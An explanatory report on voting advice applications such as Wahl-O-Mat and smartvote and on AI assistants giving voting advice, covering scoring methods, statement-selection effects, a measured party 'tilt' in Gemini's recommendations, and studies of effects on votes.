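# AI voting advice and the influence of those who set assistant defaults

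## Voting advice tools, AI assistants and default settings

A voting advice application (VAA) is an online tool that compares a voter's answers on policy statements with the positions of parties or candidates and ranks them by agreement. Voters have used such tools for decades. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, they can also ask an AI assistant, a general-purpose chatbot that replies in ordinary sentences, which party suits them. Both may suggest a party, but they use different methods, and different people control them.

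A voter in the German federal election of February 2025 might want a higher minimum wage and less immigration without knowing which party offers both. If she opens the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's best-known voting advice application (VAA), she sees 38 statements, one after another. According to *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025), the first statement concerned military support for Ukraine, and another a minimum wage of 15 euros by 2026. She clicks "agree", "disagree" or "neutral", or skips the statement. She can then mark the statements she cares about most, which count double, and choose which parties to compare, according to *Wie funktioniert der Wahl-O-Mat?*, the user guide from bpb, the federal agency for civic education that runs the tool. The result is a bar chart with the closest party at the top, and anyone who makes the same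 choices gets the same chart. She can also read each party's own answers and its reasons for them.

Now she types her two wishes into an assistant and asks who she should vote for. The assistant might refuse. When Dormuth and colleagues asked the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 a slightly different question, its view of the Wahl-O-Mat statements, it replied that "as an AI I cannot give personal opinions or evaluations". The assistant might instead summarise what each party promises on wages and immigration, ask what else matters to her, or name a party and give reasons. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, found that the models they tried would usually recommend a party when pressed. With any of these replies, she does not see a list of statements or choose which parties to compare.

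### Where voting advice applications came from

The Dutch StemWijzer began in 1989 as a booklet with 60 quotations from election platforms and a scoring table, which voters used to work out which party they agreed with most. *About the StemWijzer*, a short history by ProDemos, the civic-education organisation that runs the tool, describes this first version. Two years later the province of South Holland issued a version on floppy disk. The first online edition, in 1998, drew only 6,500 users, according to *Voting Advice Applications* by Garzia, Marschall and colleagues (2026). By 2002 the figure was 2 million. Users completed a record 9.1 million questionnaires in 2023 and 8.1 million for the early election of October 2025, according to ProDemos' *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). The tool has become an established part of the campaign. More than twenty party leaders and representatives filled in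 the 30 statements before the national press at the 2025 launch, according to ProDemos' *StemWijzer voor de Tweede Kamerverkiezing gelanceerd* (2025).

Germany followed in 2002 with the first Wahl-O-Mat, which had 27 statements and was used 3.6 million times. It covered only parties that already sat in parliament or polled above three percent. From 2009, every party with a list on the ballot could take part, according to bpb's *Die Geschichte des Wahl-O-Mat*. Voters used the tool 26 million times before the 2025 federal election and more than 160 million times in all, according to bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Landtagswahl in Sachsen-Anhalt erreicht halbe Million Nutzungen* (2026). Use also reached a record in the 2026 Saxony-Anhalt state election. Two days before the vote, bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Landtagswahl in Sachsen-Anhalt erreicht 1 Million Nutzungen* (2026) reported one million uses in a state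 of little more than two million people. The 2016 edition had reached about 488,000.

Switzerland's smartvote, which dates from 2003, matches voters with individual candidates as well as parties. This only works if candidates also answer the questionnaire, and more than 84% did so in the 2023 national elections, according to Politools' *smartvote*. Garzia and colleagues cite a September 2025 census that found at least one voting advice application (VAA) in more than 80 countries, up from 43 in 2016.

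Voting advice tools are funded in several ways. In 2025 ProDemos, which runs the Dutch StemWijzer, received €8.9 million from the interior ministry and €2.5 million from the lower house of parliament to cover all its work. It expects the ministry to cut its grant by up to €1.8 million a year from 2027. The German agency belongs to the federal government. Politools, a non-profit association, relies mainly on contributions from parties and candidates and on selling services to media partners and others, according to its *Funding* page. In Flanders a public broadcaster, a newspaper and the University of Antwerp jointly launched De Stemtest for the 2024 elections. None of these arrangements removes every interest in the outcome. Swiss parties, for example, help to pay for the tool that ranks them. But in each case voters can find out who pays.

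### How many voters use them

Usage counts for voting advice tools overstate the number of people who use them, because a voter may complete the same questionnaire twice or try several tools in one campaign, and each completion is counted. The gap can be large. Jacobs, Matthieu and Walgrave (2026), in *Vote advice applications increase young users' ideological knowledge*, report over 7 million uses of De Stemtest in 2024 in Belgium, which has 11 million people, including children.

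*How Many People Use Voting Advice Applications?* (Garzia and Ferreira da Silva, 2026) compiles surveys taken after 48 elections in 15 democracies between 2003 and 2024, in which national election researchers asked people whether they had used a voting advice application (VAA) during the campaign. In the latest elections, the share who had ranged from 20% in Switzerland to 68% in Finland, both in 2023. Finnish turnout that year was 72.6%, so nearly as many people used a VAA as voted. A majority of the voting-age population in Scandinavia and the Netherlands now uses one. Over two decades, the share has almost tripled in Finland and doubled in the Netherlands. Use is highest where many parties compete, which makes sense because a voter choosing between two parties has less need of a ranking.

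These figures are incomplete. Election researchers tend to ask about VAA use only once a tool is popular, so countries where few people use VAAs are missing. The main German election study dropped the question after 2013, which leaves no recent survey share to compare with the 26 million uses in 2025. Even the Swiss figure is disputed. Jacobs and colleagues put smartvote's coverage in 2023 at around 30% of the electorate, but it was about 20% according to both the survey and smartvote's operator, and that is the safer figure.

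VAA users tend to be younger, better educated and more interested in politics than other voters. In Garzia and Ferreira da Silva's pooled data, a 60-year-old was about 20 percentage points less likely to use a VAA than a 30-year-old. Each step up in education, from primary to secondary to tertiary, added roughly 10 points, and high political interest added about 15 over low interest. VAAs thus miss many of the voters who know least about the parties. Atkinson and Saproza expect assistants to reach more of these voters, because assistants are built into apps that millions of people already use for other reasons and because asking a question in plain words is easier than filling in a long form. This is plausible, but only surveys of assistant use can settle it.

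### Assistants and their defaults

An assistant is built around a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, based on patterns learned from an enormous body of writing. Developers usually then train the model further on people's judgements of its answers, which shapes its tone, its caution and its handling of politics. Before releasing it to the public, the company adds standing instructions, often connects the model to web search, and may let it remember earlier conversations. "Assistant" here means the model together with these additions, as people use it in ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Grok.

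An assistant's default is how it behaves when the user has changed no settings and given no special instructions. A default-setter is anyone who can change that behaviour for many users at once. This is usually the company that runs the assistant, although several layers of training and instruction shape the behaviour, and more than one firm may be responsible for them. For example, Atkinson and Saproza recount that before the 2024 US presidential election, OpenAI announced it had instructed ChatGPT not to express political preferences or recommend candidates, even to users who asked outright. The rule applied whether or not voters agreed to it or knew about it.

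Defaults matter because most people leave them alone. Changing a setting takes effort, and most settings do not seem worth it. Employers who enrol staff in a pension plan unless they opt out get more savers than employers who wait for staff to sign up, although staff have the same choice in both cases. Before changing an assistant's settings, a voter who asks it for advice would also have to suspect that a different setting could have produced a different answer. The Wahl-O-Mat makes this kind of effect visible on a page where users can change their answers and weights and watch the ranking change.

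Under the same default, an assistant can recommend different parties to two voters because they worded the question differently or because it remembers different things about them. Atkinson and Saproza point out that real users will seldom open a new account before they ask about an election, so earlier conversations are likely to influence the advice. The default-setter controls how the assistant responds to these differences between voters, but not the differences themselves.

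### What an outsider can check

The makers of a VAA have influence too. They select 30 or 38 statements from the hundreds that a campaign produces, and a party whose best issue is missing will do worse. They also decide which parties to include and which scoring rule to use, and two reasonable rules can put different parties first for the same voter. The agency behind the Wahl-O-Mat says its tool offers a first orientation and not a voting recommendation, while Politools calls its results personalised voting recommendations. A user looking at a ranked list may not notice the distinction. Stockinger, Maas and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthiness of voting advice applications in Europe*, assessed several of these tools against the European Union's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI and rated them poorly on most requirements. They wanted the makers to explain their algorithms in terms users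 can follow and to admit more clearly that the advice rests on subjective choices.

Outsiders can still inspect much of this influence. The German agency publishes the statements, every party's answers and the scoring method, which bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022) sets out as a grid. A critic with those documents could recompute any user's ranking by hand. The parties supply their own positions, so they can hardly complain that the tool has misrepresented them. They may answer tactically, however. Stockinger and colleagues mention a Finnish case in which the newspaper Helsingin Sanomat suspected a party of choosing answers that would place it in an empty corner of the political map in the newspaper's VAA. Atkinson and Saproza write that VAAs nearly always make their matching method explicit, and Stockinger and colleagues mostly complain about how well the makers explain it.

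An assistant has no such grid. A company can publish the instructions it gives its assistant, and some assistants show a version of their reasoning before they answer. These disclosures help, but they don't fully explain why an assistant recommended a particular party to a particular voter. The recommendation comes from patterns that training has spread across a very large number of parameters, and Atkinson and Saproza consider the effect of the developers' own values on it "all but impossible to trace".

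Party positions are less reliable as well, because the assistant has to supply them from its training or from a search. Dormuth and colleagues tested this on Wahl.Chat, an election chatbot that combined an OpenAI model with the party manifestos. Its account of a party's position differed from the party's own answer to the Wahl-O-Mat in 25% of cases, and was the opposite in about 5.5%. Those results date from early 2025, and newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but the Wahl-O-Mat avoids this kind of error entirely because it uses the parties' own answers. An assistant could also answer the same question differently on another day. Anyone who wants to know what an assistant recommends therefore has to ask it many times, on behalf of many kinds of voter, and count how often it recommends each party.

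### Reach, uptake and tilt

The influence of those who set an assistant's defaults depends on how many voters ask it for advice, what advice they get and how many of them act on it. Each of these needs to be measured separately.

Reach is the share of voters who ask an assistant for help choosing how to vote. It is much smaller than the share who use assistants at all, and smaller than the share who use them to read about politics.

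Uptake is the share of people asking for voting advice who vote as recommended and would otherwise have voted differently. It excludes a Green supporter who is advised to vote Green and does so, but would have done so anyway. Experience with VAAs suggests that such cases are common. In University of Düsseldorf surveys summarised by bpb, about 90% of Wahl-O-Mat users said the result matched their political position exactly or roughly, and only 10% were surprised by it.

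Tilt is a party's share of an assistant's recommendations minus its share under a stated benchmark, in percentage points. Atkinson and Saproza gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes and spending, immigration and climate, and asked it to pick a party for each voter. It chose the far-right AfD for 29% of them. Their benchmark was a proximity model, which recommends the party with the smallest total distance from the voter's positions, and it chose the AfD for 19%. The AfD's tilt was therefore +10 points. The left-wing Die Linke received 2% of recommendations against 5% under the benchmark, a tilt of −3. The AfD's tilt would have been about +14 if the benchmark had been the votes these people said they had cast, of which the party won just under 15%, so a tilt can only be interpreted alongside its benchmark. A tilt also does not show intent. Atkinson and Saproza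 cannot say what caused the AfD's tilt, and one of their guesses is that the party appears more often in the training data because it has attracted so much attention.

To a first approximation the three multiply:

change in a party's vote share ≈ reach × uptake × tilt

With invented numbers, if 20% of voters ask, 5% of those switch to the party recommended, and the tilt is 10 points, the party gains 0.2 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.1 points, or 50,000 votes in an election with 50 million. This estimate depends on voters who receive the tilted advice switching as readily as everyone else who asks, and their actual rate could be higher or lower. They may be reluctant to switch to a party far from their own views. But most of the extra AfD recommendations in Atkinson and Saproza's test went to voters whom the benchmark had matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP, and voters may accept a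 move to a neighbouring party more easily.

The effect of default settings also depends on how many organisations choose them. Where voters use several assistants, the total effect is the sum of each assistant's reach multiplied by its tilt, so opposite tilts partly cancel. If most of those who ask use the same assistant, little offsets its tilt, and one company's decision accounts for nearly the whole effect. Voting advice is already concentrated in the Netherlands, where a single organisation runs the most popular VAA, StemWijzer. But StemWijzer advises Dutch voters, and its maker depends on Dutch public money. A company that changes the default of a global assistant changes it in every country where people use it, unless it makes an exception.

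## How a voting advice tool turns answers into a ranking of parties

A VAA's calculation can be simple enough to do on paper. In the Wahl-O-Mat, a party gets 2 points for a statement if it gave the same answer as the voter, 1 point if only one of them was neutral, and 0 if they gave opposite answers. According to bpb's scoring grid, statements the voter marks as important count double (4, 2 or 0 points), and statements the voter skips don't count. The tool then ranks the parties by the percentage of their maximum possible points that they scored.

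Suppose a voter agrees with all four statements in a very short questionnaire, and two parties have answered as follows.

| Statement | Voter | Party A | Points for A | Party B | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agree | agree | 2 | agree | 2 |
| 2 | agree | agree | 2 | disagree | 0 |
| 3 | agree | disagree | 0 | agree | 2 |
| 4 | agree | neutral | 1 | agree | 2 |
| Total | | | 5 of 8 | | 6 of 8 |

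Party B comes first, with 75% to Party A's 62.5%. The tool's makers could reverse that order without any change in the voter's or the parties' views.

### Choosing the statements

One way is to change a question. If the makers replace statement 4 with one that the voter and Party A support and Party B opposes, A wins by 6 points to 4, though both questionnaires might be reasonable.

The makers of the Wahl-O-Mat choose its statements in stages, according to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf. A group of about 10 to 25 young people, helped by political scientists, statisticians and journalists, drafts around 100 statements from the parties' election programmes. The group cuts these to about 80, looking for clear wording, political relevance and balance between the parties. After the parties have answered, the makers use a statistical check to remove statements that do not distinguish the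 parties well enough, and settle on 38, spread evenly across topics.

The check makes sense because a statement that every party supports adds the same number of points to each and cannot affect the ranking. But it also leaves users seeing little of what the parties agree on. Makers also choose whether to cover topics evenly. The makers of a Flemish tool, Doe De Stemtest, gave more statements to large issues such as welfare and immigration than to European affairs. This weighting is closer to what an election is about, but it requires the makers to judge which issues are large.

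*Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection* (Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans, 2009) measured how much the choice of statements affects the result. The study used 50 statements that political scientists had drafted for Doe De Stemtest before Belgium's 2007 election. The parties and a random sample of 1,000 Dutch-speaking Belgians had answered all 50. The finished tool had room for 36, and there are about 937 billion ways to pick 36 statements from 50. The researchers drew 500,000 of these sets at random and recorded which party came first for each respondent with each set.

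The Christian democratic list, the largest in that election, came first for 5% of respondents under its least favourable set of statements and for 32% under its most favourable. The liberals ranged from 0.3% to 23%, and the far-right Vlaams Belang from 4% to 26%. Most of the half a million sets drawn gave results well inside these extremes. The Christian democrats averaged 16% with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so about two-thirds of the sets put them between 12% and 20%. That range is still wide, given that all 50 statements had already passed the makers' tests of relevance and balance.

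The same spread affects any benchmark for an assistant. A tilt of three or four points could appear or vanish if the statements were replaced with an equally defensible set. The AfD's tilt of +10 in the test by Atkinson and Saproza is larger, but their benchmark rests on only three issues. A ranking based on so few answers is probably more sensitive to the choice of issues than one based on 36.

Real tools have produced swings of this size. According to figures cited by Walgrave and colleagues, the Dutch StemWijzer recommended the Christian democratic CDA to 11% of users in 2002, 3% within a year, and 15% in 2006. They doubt that Dutch opinion changed that much that quickly. In 2006, only 43% of people who used both StemWijzer and its rival Kieskompas got the same advice from the two. Walgrave and colleagues attribute this mainly to the statements, but the two tools also score answers differently,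 so the comparison cannot isolate the statements' effect.

Lefevere and Walgrave (2014), in *A perfect match?*, compared the Flemish tool's output with a standard model that matches voters and parties on a single left-right scale. The two resembled each other, which suggests that the tool's results are not arbitrary. Statement selection seems to matter most for the choice between parties already close to the voter.

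### Fixing the parties' positions

The makers then need each party's answers. They can ask the party, work out the answers from its documents and speeches, or do both.

Asking parties for their positions is quick and gives the answers authority. In the Wahl-O-Mat, each party's executive board or managing director authorises its answers. Smartvote requires individual candidates to answer every question to appear in its recommendations, although voters may skip as many as they like. The weakness of asking is that parties can answer tactically.

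Coding by outsiders makes this harder and also covers parties that refuse to reply. But it depends on the coders' judgement and on a party having said enough in public, which a new or very small party may not have done. According to Vox Pop Labs' *Methodenbericht Wahl Navi*, the makers of the German tool Wahl Navi combined the two methods by reviewing politicians' public statements on each topic and contacting every party directly.

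Researchers who need party positions but aren't building a voting advice application often use expert surveys. Atkinson and Saproza used the 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which specialists on each country place its parties on numbered scales.

These sources agree more on some issues than on others. *Matching voters to parties* (Wagner and Ruusuvirta, 2012) compared party positions from 13 VAAs in seven European countries with expert surveys and manifestos. The match was strong for the general left-right scale and economic policy, and weaker for immigration and the environment. The comparison does not show which source was wrong, but the weaker match matters for the German test of Gemini because two of the three issues in its benchmark are immigration and climate. More encouragingly, Garzia and colleagues report that a 2026 study by Mattia Gatti found broad agreement between VAAs and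 survey-based measures on how close parties are to voters.

### Measuring the distance

A proximity model turns the two sets of answers into one number for each party. Atkinson and Saproza write it as

congruence with party j = − Σᵢ wᵢ × |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|

where xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢⱼ is the party's position on it, and wᵢ is the weight of the issue. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, whichever side the party is on. A party that agrees with the voter on everything scores zero, and every disagreement pushes the score further below zero.

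The Wahl-O-Mat's point system is equivalent to this model. With disagree coded as 0, neutral as 1 and agree as 2, Party A in the example is 0 + 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 steps from the voter and Party B is 2 steps away, so their congruence is −3 and −2. A party loses one point for each step, so subtracting the steps from the maximum of 8 gives the Wahl-O-Mat scores of 5 and 6.

Adding up gaps in this way gives the city-block distance. Smartvote also uses it, with a finer scale. On its standard questions, "yes" is worth 100, "rather yes" 75, "rather no" 25 and "no" 0, with no neutral option. Smartvote's *Methodenbeschreibung* (2026) gives the example of a voter who says yes four times and a candidate who answers no, rather no, rather yes and yes. The gaps are 100, 75, 25 and 0, which add up to 200 of a possible 400, a match of 50%. Such percentages depend on the formula, as smartvote's *Voting recommendation*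 warns users, so a 70% match in one tool may mean something different in another. Smartvote itself used a different method until 2025.

Other rules are just as easy to defend. Makers could square each gap before adding, as the Euclidean (straight-line) distance does, so that one complete disagreement counts for more than several mild ones. For example, on a five-point scale, one party might be two steps from the voter on each of two statements, while another matches her on the first and is four steps away on the second. The city-block distance is 4 for both, so they tie. With squared gaps, the totals are 8 and 16, so the first party ranks higher.

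StemWijzer in effect counts only exact matches. This works when there are few possible answers. On very long scales, though, two people who broadly agree seldom choose the same point, and Rosema and Louwerse (2016), in *Response Scales in Voting Advice Applications*, found that counting only exact matches there makes the advice seem almost arbitrary.

A deeper disagreement is about what the answers mean. If a town must either build a road or not build it, "fully agree" and "agree" both mean building it and differ only in strength. Directional models, which go back to the political scientists Rabinowitz and Macdonald, therefore multiply the voter's position by the party's instead of measuring the distance between them. On a scale from −2 (strong opposition) to +2 (strong support), a voter at +1 is equally far from a neutral party at 0 and a strongly supportive one at +2. Multiplying gives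 0 for the neutral party and 2 for the supportive one, so the supportive party is the better match. Rosema and Louwerse cite a study in which a directional model predicted voters' actual preferences slightly better than Euclidean distance did. They add that a VAA is meant to assess how well parties match a voter, so predicting existing preferences does not settle which rule is right.

Some tools first condense the answers into a position on a map. Kieskompas, for instance, places users and parties on two axes. The map gives a quick overview but can hide disagreement. If questions about pensions and unemployment benefits count equally toward the same left-right axis, a voter who wants higher pensions and lower unemployment benefits lands in the middle. A party that wants lower pensions and higher unemployment benefits lands there too, although it disagrees with the voter on both questions.

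Louwerse and Rosema (2014), in *The design effects of voting advice applications*, used real voters' answers to StemWijzer to test how much the choice of model matters. A majority of those users would have received different advice under another spatial model. The number of times each party came first also depended strongly on the method, so the effects did not cancel out across users.

The number of answer options also affects the advice. For the 2014 Dutch local elections, a tool called De Stem Van had users answer with a slider on a 101-point scale. Rosema and Louwerse rounded the answers of 7,318 users in three towns, along with the parties' answers, to shorter scales and recalculated the advice using Euclidean distance.

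| Answer options | Users who kept the same top party | Correlation with the original party scores |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 89% | 0.99 |
| 5 | 73% | 0.95 |
| 3 | 64% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.61 |

The rounding captures only the loss of detail, and the full effect could be larger because people may also answer differently when they see other options. A longer scale is not always better, though. Rosema and Louwerse cite survey research in which answers became less reliable once a scale had more than about ten points, because people cannot place their opinions that finely.

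The middle option causes problems however many points the scale has. Holleman and Kamoen report that users of Greek and Dutch tools chose it when they did not care, when they were torn and when they did not know enough to answer. A formula counts all of these as a moderate opinion. A "skip" or "no opinion" button only partly solves this, since users choose it for the same mixture of reasons. Explaining the statements may help more. In three experiments summarised by Garzia and colleagues, users of VAAs with a built-in chatbot were less confused than users of standard ones.

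### Weighting the issues

In the four-statement example, Party B led 6 points to 5. If the voter marks statement 2 as important, Party A gets 4 points for it instead of 2, and Party B still gets none. Party A then leads 7 to 6, out of a possible 10.

This seems right if statement 2 is what she cares about most. But the makers chose the factor of two, and she might care about the issue five times as much as the others or only slightly more. Smartvote lets users weight each question by 2, 1 or 0.5. More levels would let her express her priorities more precisely, but they would also take more work, and the added precision would be false if she is guessing.

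Makers can also set the weights themselves. Walgrave and colleagues repeated their 500,000 simulations with weights based on how much space each party's manifesto gave to an issue, so that a match on welfare counted for more with a party that wrote a lot about it. The choice of statements then mattered more, because adding or dropping a statement has a larger effect when it carries extra weight. The standard deviation of a party's share of the advice rose from 4.3 to 5.5 points on average across the five main parties, and for the liberals it more than doubled, from 3.9 to 8.4.

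Even without explicit weights, a questionnaire with five statements on immigration and one on pensions gives immigration five times the influence, whether or not its makers intended that. In *Assessing the applicability of vote advice applications for estimating party positions*, König and Nyhuis (2020) reweighted the statements in the 2017 Wahl-O-Mat using outside sources and found that their estimates of the parties' positions barely changed. This suggests that the hidden weighting matters little for mapping a party system, but it could still change the ranking for a voter whose two best matches are only a few points apart.

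### Displaying the result

A difference of a few points between parties is easy to overlook on a results page. With 38 unweighted statements, a party can score at most 76 points. If a voter changes one answer from agree to disagree, a party that agreed loses 2 points and a party that disagreed gains 2, so the gap between them shifts by 4 points, or about 5 percentage points. In bpb's worked example with four unnamed parties, Party 3 leads Party 2 by 62.8% to 57.0%. The voter agreed with statement 20 and marked it as important. If she had disagreed with it instead, Party 2 would have led by 53 points to 50.

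Rosema and Louwerse recommend that tools show an ordered list and avoid highlighting the "best match". Their figures support this. Cutting the scale from 101 points to five changed the top party for about a quarter of users but hardly changed the parties' scores, which suggests that many of the switches were between parties with nearly equal scores. The Wahl-O-Mat already shows the percentage match for every party the user selects.

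Charts and maps can show more than a list, but they may be based on a different calculation. Smartvote's spider chart plots answers on eight axes, such as economic liberalism, and leaves out the user's weights. Its map, the "smartmap", uses a statistical model to find the point in two dimensions that best explains each candidate's answers (smartvote, *Methodenbeschreibung*, 2026). A candidate can top the weighted list without being the closest to the user on the map.

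### What a policy match leaves out

Even a perfect measure of agreement would cover only part of what voters consider. Wagner and Ruusuvirta conclude that VAAs mostly leave out whether a party is competent and whether voters want to hold it to account for its record. A voter may agree with a governing party's whole programme but want it out of office because it has run the hospitals badly. She may also distrust a party's promises or its leader. VAAs compare policies rather than their results, so a voter who mainly wants lower unemployment gets a score for each proposed measure but no estimate of which party would reduce unemployment.

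Whether it makes sense to vote for the closest match also depends on election rules. In Germany, a party normally needs 5% of the party vote, or three constituency wins, to take seats from its list. In 2025 the liberal FDP and the left-wing populist BSW both fell short, so anyone who gave either one their party vote after the Wahl-O-Mat ranked it first elected nobody with that vote. In a district with a single seat, a voter may reasonably skip her closest match and support the stronger of two acceptable candidates. Where parties govern in coalitions, she may choose her second-closest party to strengthen it against a coalition partner she dislikes.

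Walgrave and colleagues point out that ignoring such calculations may favour small parties and lead to more fragmented parliaments, because a party with little chance of power can rank as high as one that is about to govern. This could also be a benefit, since small parties struggle to get attention for their policies.

The omissions help to explain why advice and votes differ so much. In the Flemish simulations, the socialist list came first for 39% of respondents on average, but it won 16% of the vote in 2007. Part of the gap may come from the 50 statements, and part from voters who agreed with the socialists but had other reasons to vote for another party. Some researchers have judged a scoring rule by how closely its advice matches real votes. By that standard, the best VAA would recommend the party each person was already going to vote for. Stockinger and colleagues note that there is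 no established correct answer to whom someone should vote for, so any benchmark for an assistant must be justified.

The makers of VAAs reply that they never meant a policy match to decide anyone's vote. The agency behind the Wahl-O-Mat calls its result a first orientation, and Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf lists conversations at home, at school and at work among the tool's aims. On this view, a VAA covers the part of the decision that takes the most reading, and voters add what they know about leaders, coalitions and each party's chances.

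Some users do treat it this way. Garzia and colleagues describe a study that tracked how a representative sample of Danes used a VAA. Most concentrated on the party they already preferred, but many also spent a lot of time comparing alternatives, especially if they were undecided or interested in politics. The reply is less convincing when a tool is advertised as doing more. *Bundestag election (2025)*, an article on a German information portal, introduced the Wahl-O-Mat as a tool that helps voters decide "which party is right for them", and a percentage beside a party's name can easily look like an answer.

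## Measuring whether voting advice tools change votes

In surveys after the Swiss federal elections of 2007, 2011 and 2015, users of the voting advice tool smartvote were 16.9 percentage points more likely than non-users to say they had voted. In *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?*, Benesch, Heim and colleagues compared this gap with official results from the cantons (Swiss states), which adopted smartvote at different times. Introducing smartvote changed turnout in cantonal elections by an estimated 0.06 percentage points. Most of the gap probably exists because voting advice tools attract people who are already interested in politics.

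Vote choice has the same problem. A voter who has begun to doubt her party is more likely to seek advice and also more likely to change party, whatever the tool advises. If researchers compare users with non-users, they count her switch as an effect of the tool. To measure uptake, which counts only votes that the advice changed, they need to know how users would have voted without the tool, which nobody can observe. Every study therefore relies on a substitute for that information.

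### Comparing users with similar non-users

Matching estimates a tool's effect by pairing each user with a non-user of, for example, the same age, education and political interest, and comparing how they voted. This removes the differences that a survey has measured, but surveys rarely cover the doubts that led someone to look for advice. In panel studies, researchers interview the same people before and after they use a tool. This deals with lasting traits such as education, but doubts that arise between the interviews still distort the result.

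Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz, in *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications*, pooled the research up to 2019, which comprised 55 effects from 22 studies with 73,673 participants in 9 countries. They report odds ratios, which divide the users' odds of an outcome by the non-users' odds. The odds are the chance that the outcome happens divided by the chance that it does not, and a ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. The pooled ratio was 1.87 for turnout, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.50 to 2.33. For vote choice it was 1.44, with an interval of 1.16 to 1.78.

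An odds ratio of 1.44 does not mean that 44% of users changed their vote, or that they were 44% more likely to. With p₀ as the non-users' rate, the users' rate is

p₁ = (OR × p₀) / (1 − p₀ + OR × p₀)

If 30% of non-users change party, the formula gives 0.432 / 1.132, or about 38%, for users, a difference of 8 percentage points. If 18% of non-users change party, the same odds ratio gives 24% for users, a difference of 6 points.

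In this meta-analysis, "vote choice" means switching parties, so even those 8 points don't measure how many people followed the advice. Of the 21 effects, 16 compare a person's vote with their vote at the previous election, and 5 compare voting intentions before and after using the tool in the same campaign. A switch counts whichever party the voter moves to, so someone who leaves the party the tool ranked first adds to the apparent effect, and someone who would have left that party but stayed because of the advice reduces it. Comparisons across two elections also include switches made for other reasons in the years between. In the five within-campaign comparisons, the ratio was only about 1.2, and its interval included 1.

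The estimates also depend heavily on the research design.

| Design | Odds ratio for turnout | Odds ratio for switching |
|---|---|---|
| Users and non-users compared once | 2.2 | no studies |
| Same people before and after | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Matching and similar corrections | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Randomised experiments | 1.24 (0.90 to 1.72) | 1.04 (0.87 to 1.25) |

From a baseline of 30%, a ratio of 1.04 gives 31%, with an interval from 27% to 35%. Statistical corrections did not bring the switching estimate closer to the experimental one. The two studies that used them, both Swiss, found larger effects than the uncorrected panels. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz tested whether journals' preference for positive findings could explain the high averages and thought it unlikely. Self-selection is the better explanation, though the experiments also have problems.

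### Encouraging a random half

In an encouragement experiment, researchers invite a randomly chosen half of a survey sample to use a tool and later ask everyone how they voted. Because the invitations are random, the two halves should have similar doubts, interests and education. But researchers cannot make people accept the invitation or stop the others from finding the tool themselves. In a Swiss experiment before the 2011 election, 83% of the invited group and 69% of the rest used smartvote. The invitation therefore changed whether only 14 people in every 100 used the tool, so a 5-point effect on those people's votes would appear as a 0.7-point difference between the groups.

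Researchers can correct for this by dividing the difference in votes by the difference in use. When the difference in use is 0.14, this also multiplies the uncertainty by about seven, and the corrected figure applies only to people who use a tool when asked to and otherwise don't. These people may take the advice less seriously than people who sought it out. The samples were also small, with between 211 and 1,775 participants in each of the meta-analysis's five experiments on switching.

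*Quality Not Quantity* (Frese, Hix and Lachat, 2025) reports a much larger version, with 6,501 people in Germany, Italy and France around the European Parliament election of June 2024. The researchers invited a random half to use EuroMPmatch, a tool that compares users' answers with how members of the European Parliament actually voted. About 40% of those invited used it. After the election, the invited and uninvited groups did not differ detectably in turnout, in how often they had switched party (about 18% in each group), or in what they knew about the parties and EU policies.

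This rules out large effects on switching but not modest ones. The researchers calculate that an experiment of this size has a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. For an event that happens to 18% of people, that is nearly 4 percentage points across everyone invited, or nearly 10 points among the 40% who used the tool. The experiment could easily miss an uptake of 3%, especially since people can follow the advice without switching their vote.

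Frese and colleagues therefore also looked at which party users voted for. As in the Wahl-O-Mat, a single answer can decide which of two nearly level parties comes first, although the user agrees with both about equally. They plotted the chance of voting for a party against its percentage match and looked for a jump at the point where the party takes first place, a method called regression discontinuity. Across 10,535 user-party pairs, first place added 2 to 6 percentage points to the chance of a vote, depending on the specification. They found no such jump at fake thresholds. So users seem to have switched parties about as often as non-users, but more often to a party they agreed with.

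The result has weaknesses. The estimate of the jump became less precise as the researchers narrowed the comparison to closer ties, and it was no longer statistically significant when they used about half the main range of scores. Hix helped to develop the tool, although the team registered its main analyses before collecting the data. The 2 to 6 points are the difference between ranking a party first and ranking it second, not between using the tool and not using it. If a voter torn between two parties would otherwise have been equally likely to choose either, the tool's effect on her vote is half the jump. But the full jump is more relevant to anyone who can decide which party comes first.

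### Asking before or after the advice

Researchers can also build the experiment into a public tool instead of inviting people to use one. They ask a random half of its users about their preferences before the results appear, and the other half afterwards. Everyone has chosen to use the tool, and the researchers know what advice each person got. In *The Impact of Voter Advice Applications (VAAs) in Divided Places*, Mendez, Garry and colleagues used a field experiment in Northern Ireland to show that such advice affects support for parties.

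*Do voting advice applications affect party preferences?* (Germann, Mendez and Gemenis, 2023) repeated the test in Bulgaria, Greece, Romania, Spain and the United Kingdom before the European elections of May 2019, and again before the British general election that December. Users rated how likely they were to vote for each party on a scale from 0 to 10. The tools scored users' agreement with each party from −100 to +100 and coloured scores above 40 green. A green match raised a party's rating by 0.25 to 0.5 points on average, and a poor match, shown in red, tended to lower it by a similar amount. Ratings shifted in line with the advice in all six experiments, whose samples ranged from about 1,700 people in Bulgaria to more than 21,000 in Britain before the European elections.

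Many users left before they reached the second set of questions, which could have spoiled the comparison. To prevent this, the researchers showed both groups a pop-up 30 seconds into the results page. It asked one group to rate the parties and the other an unrelated question about turnout. The researchers analysed only people who answered the pop-up, between about 20% and 44% of users, and the two groups answered at nearly the same rate. The design cannot show whether the effect lasts until election day, because everyone sees the advice within minutes.

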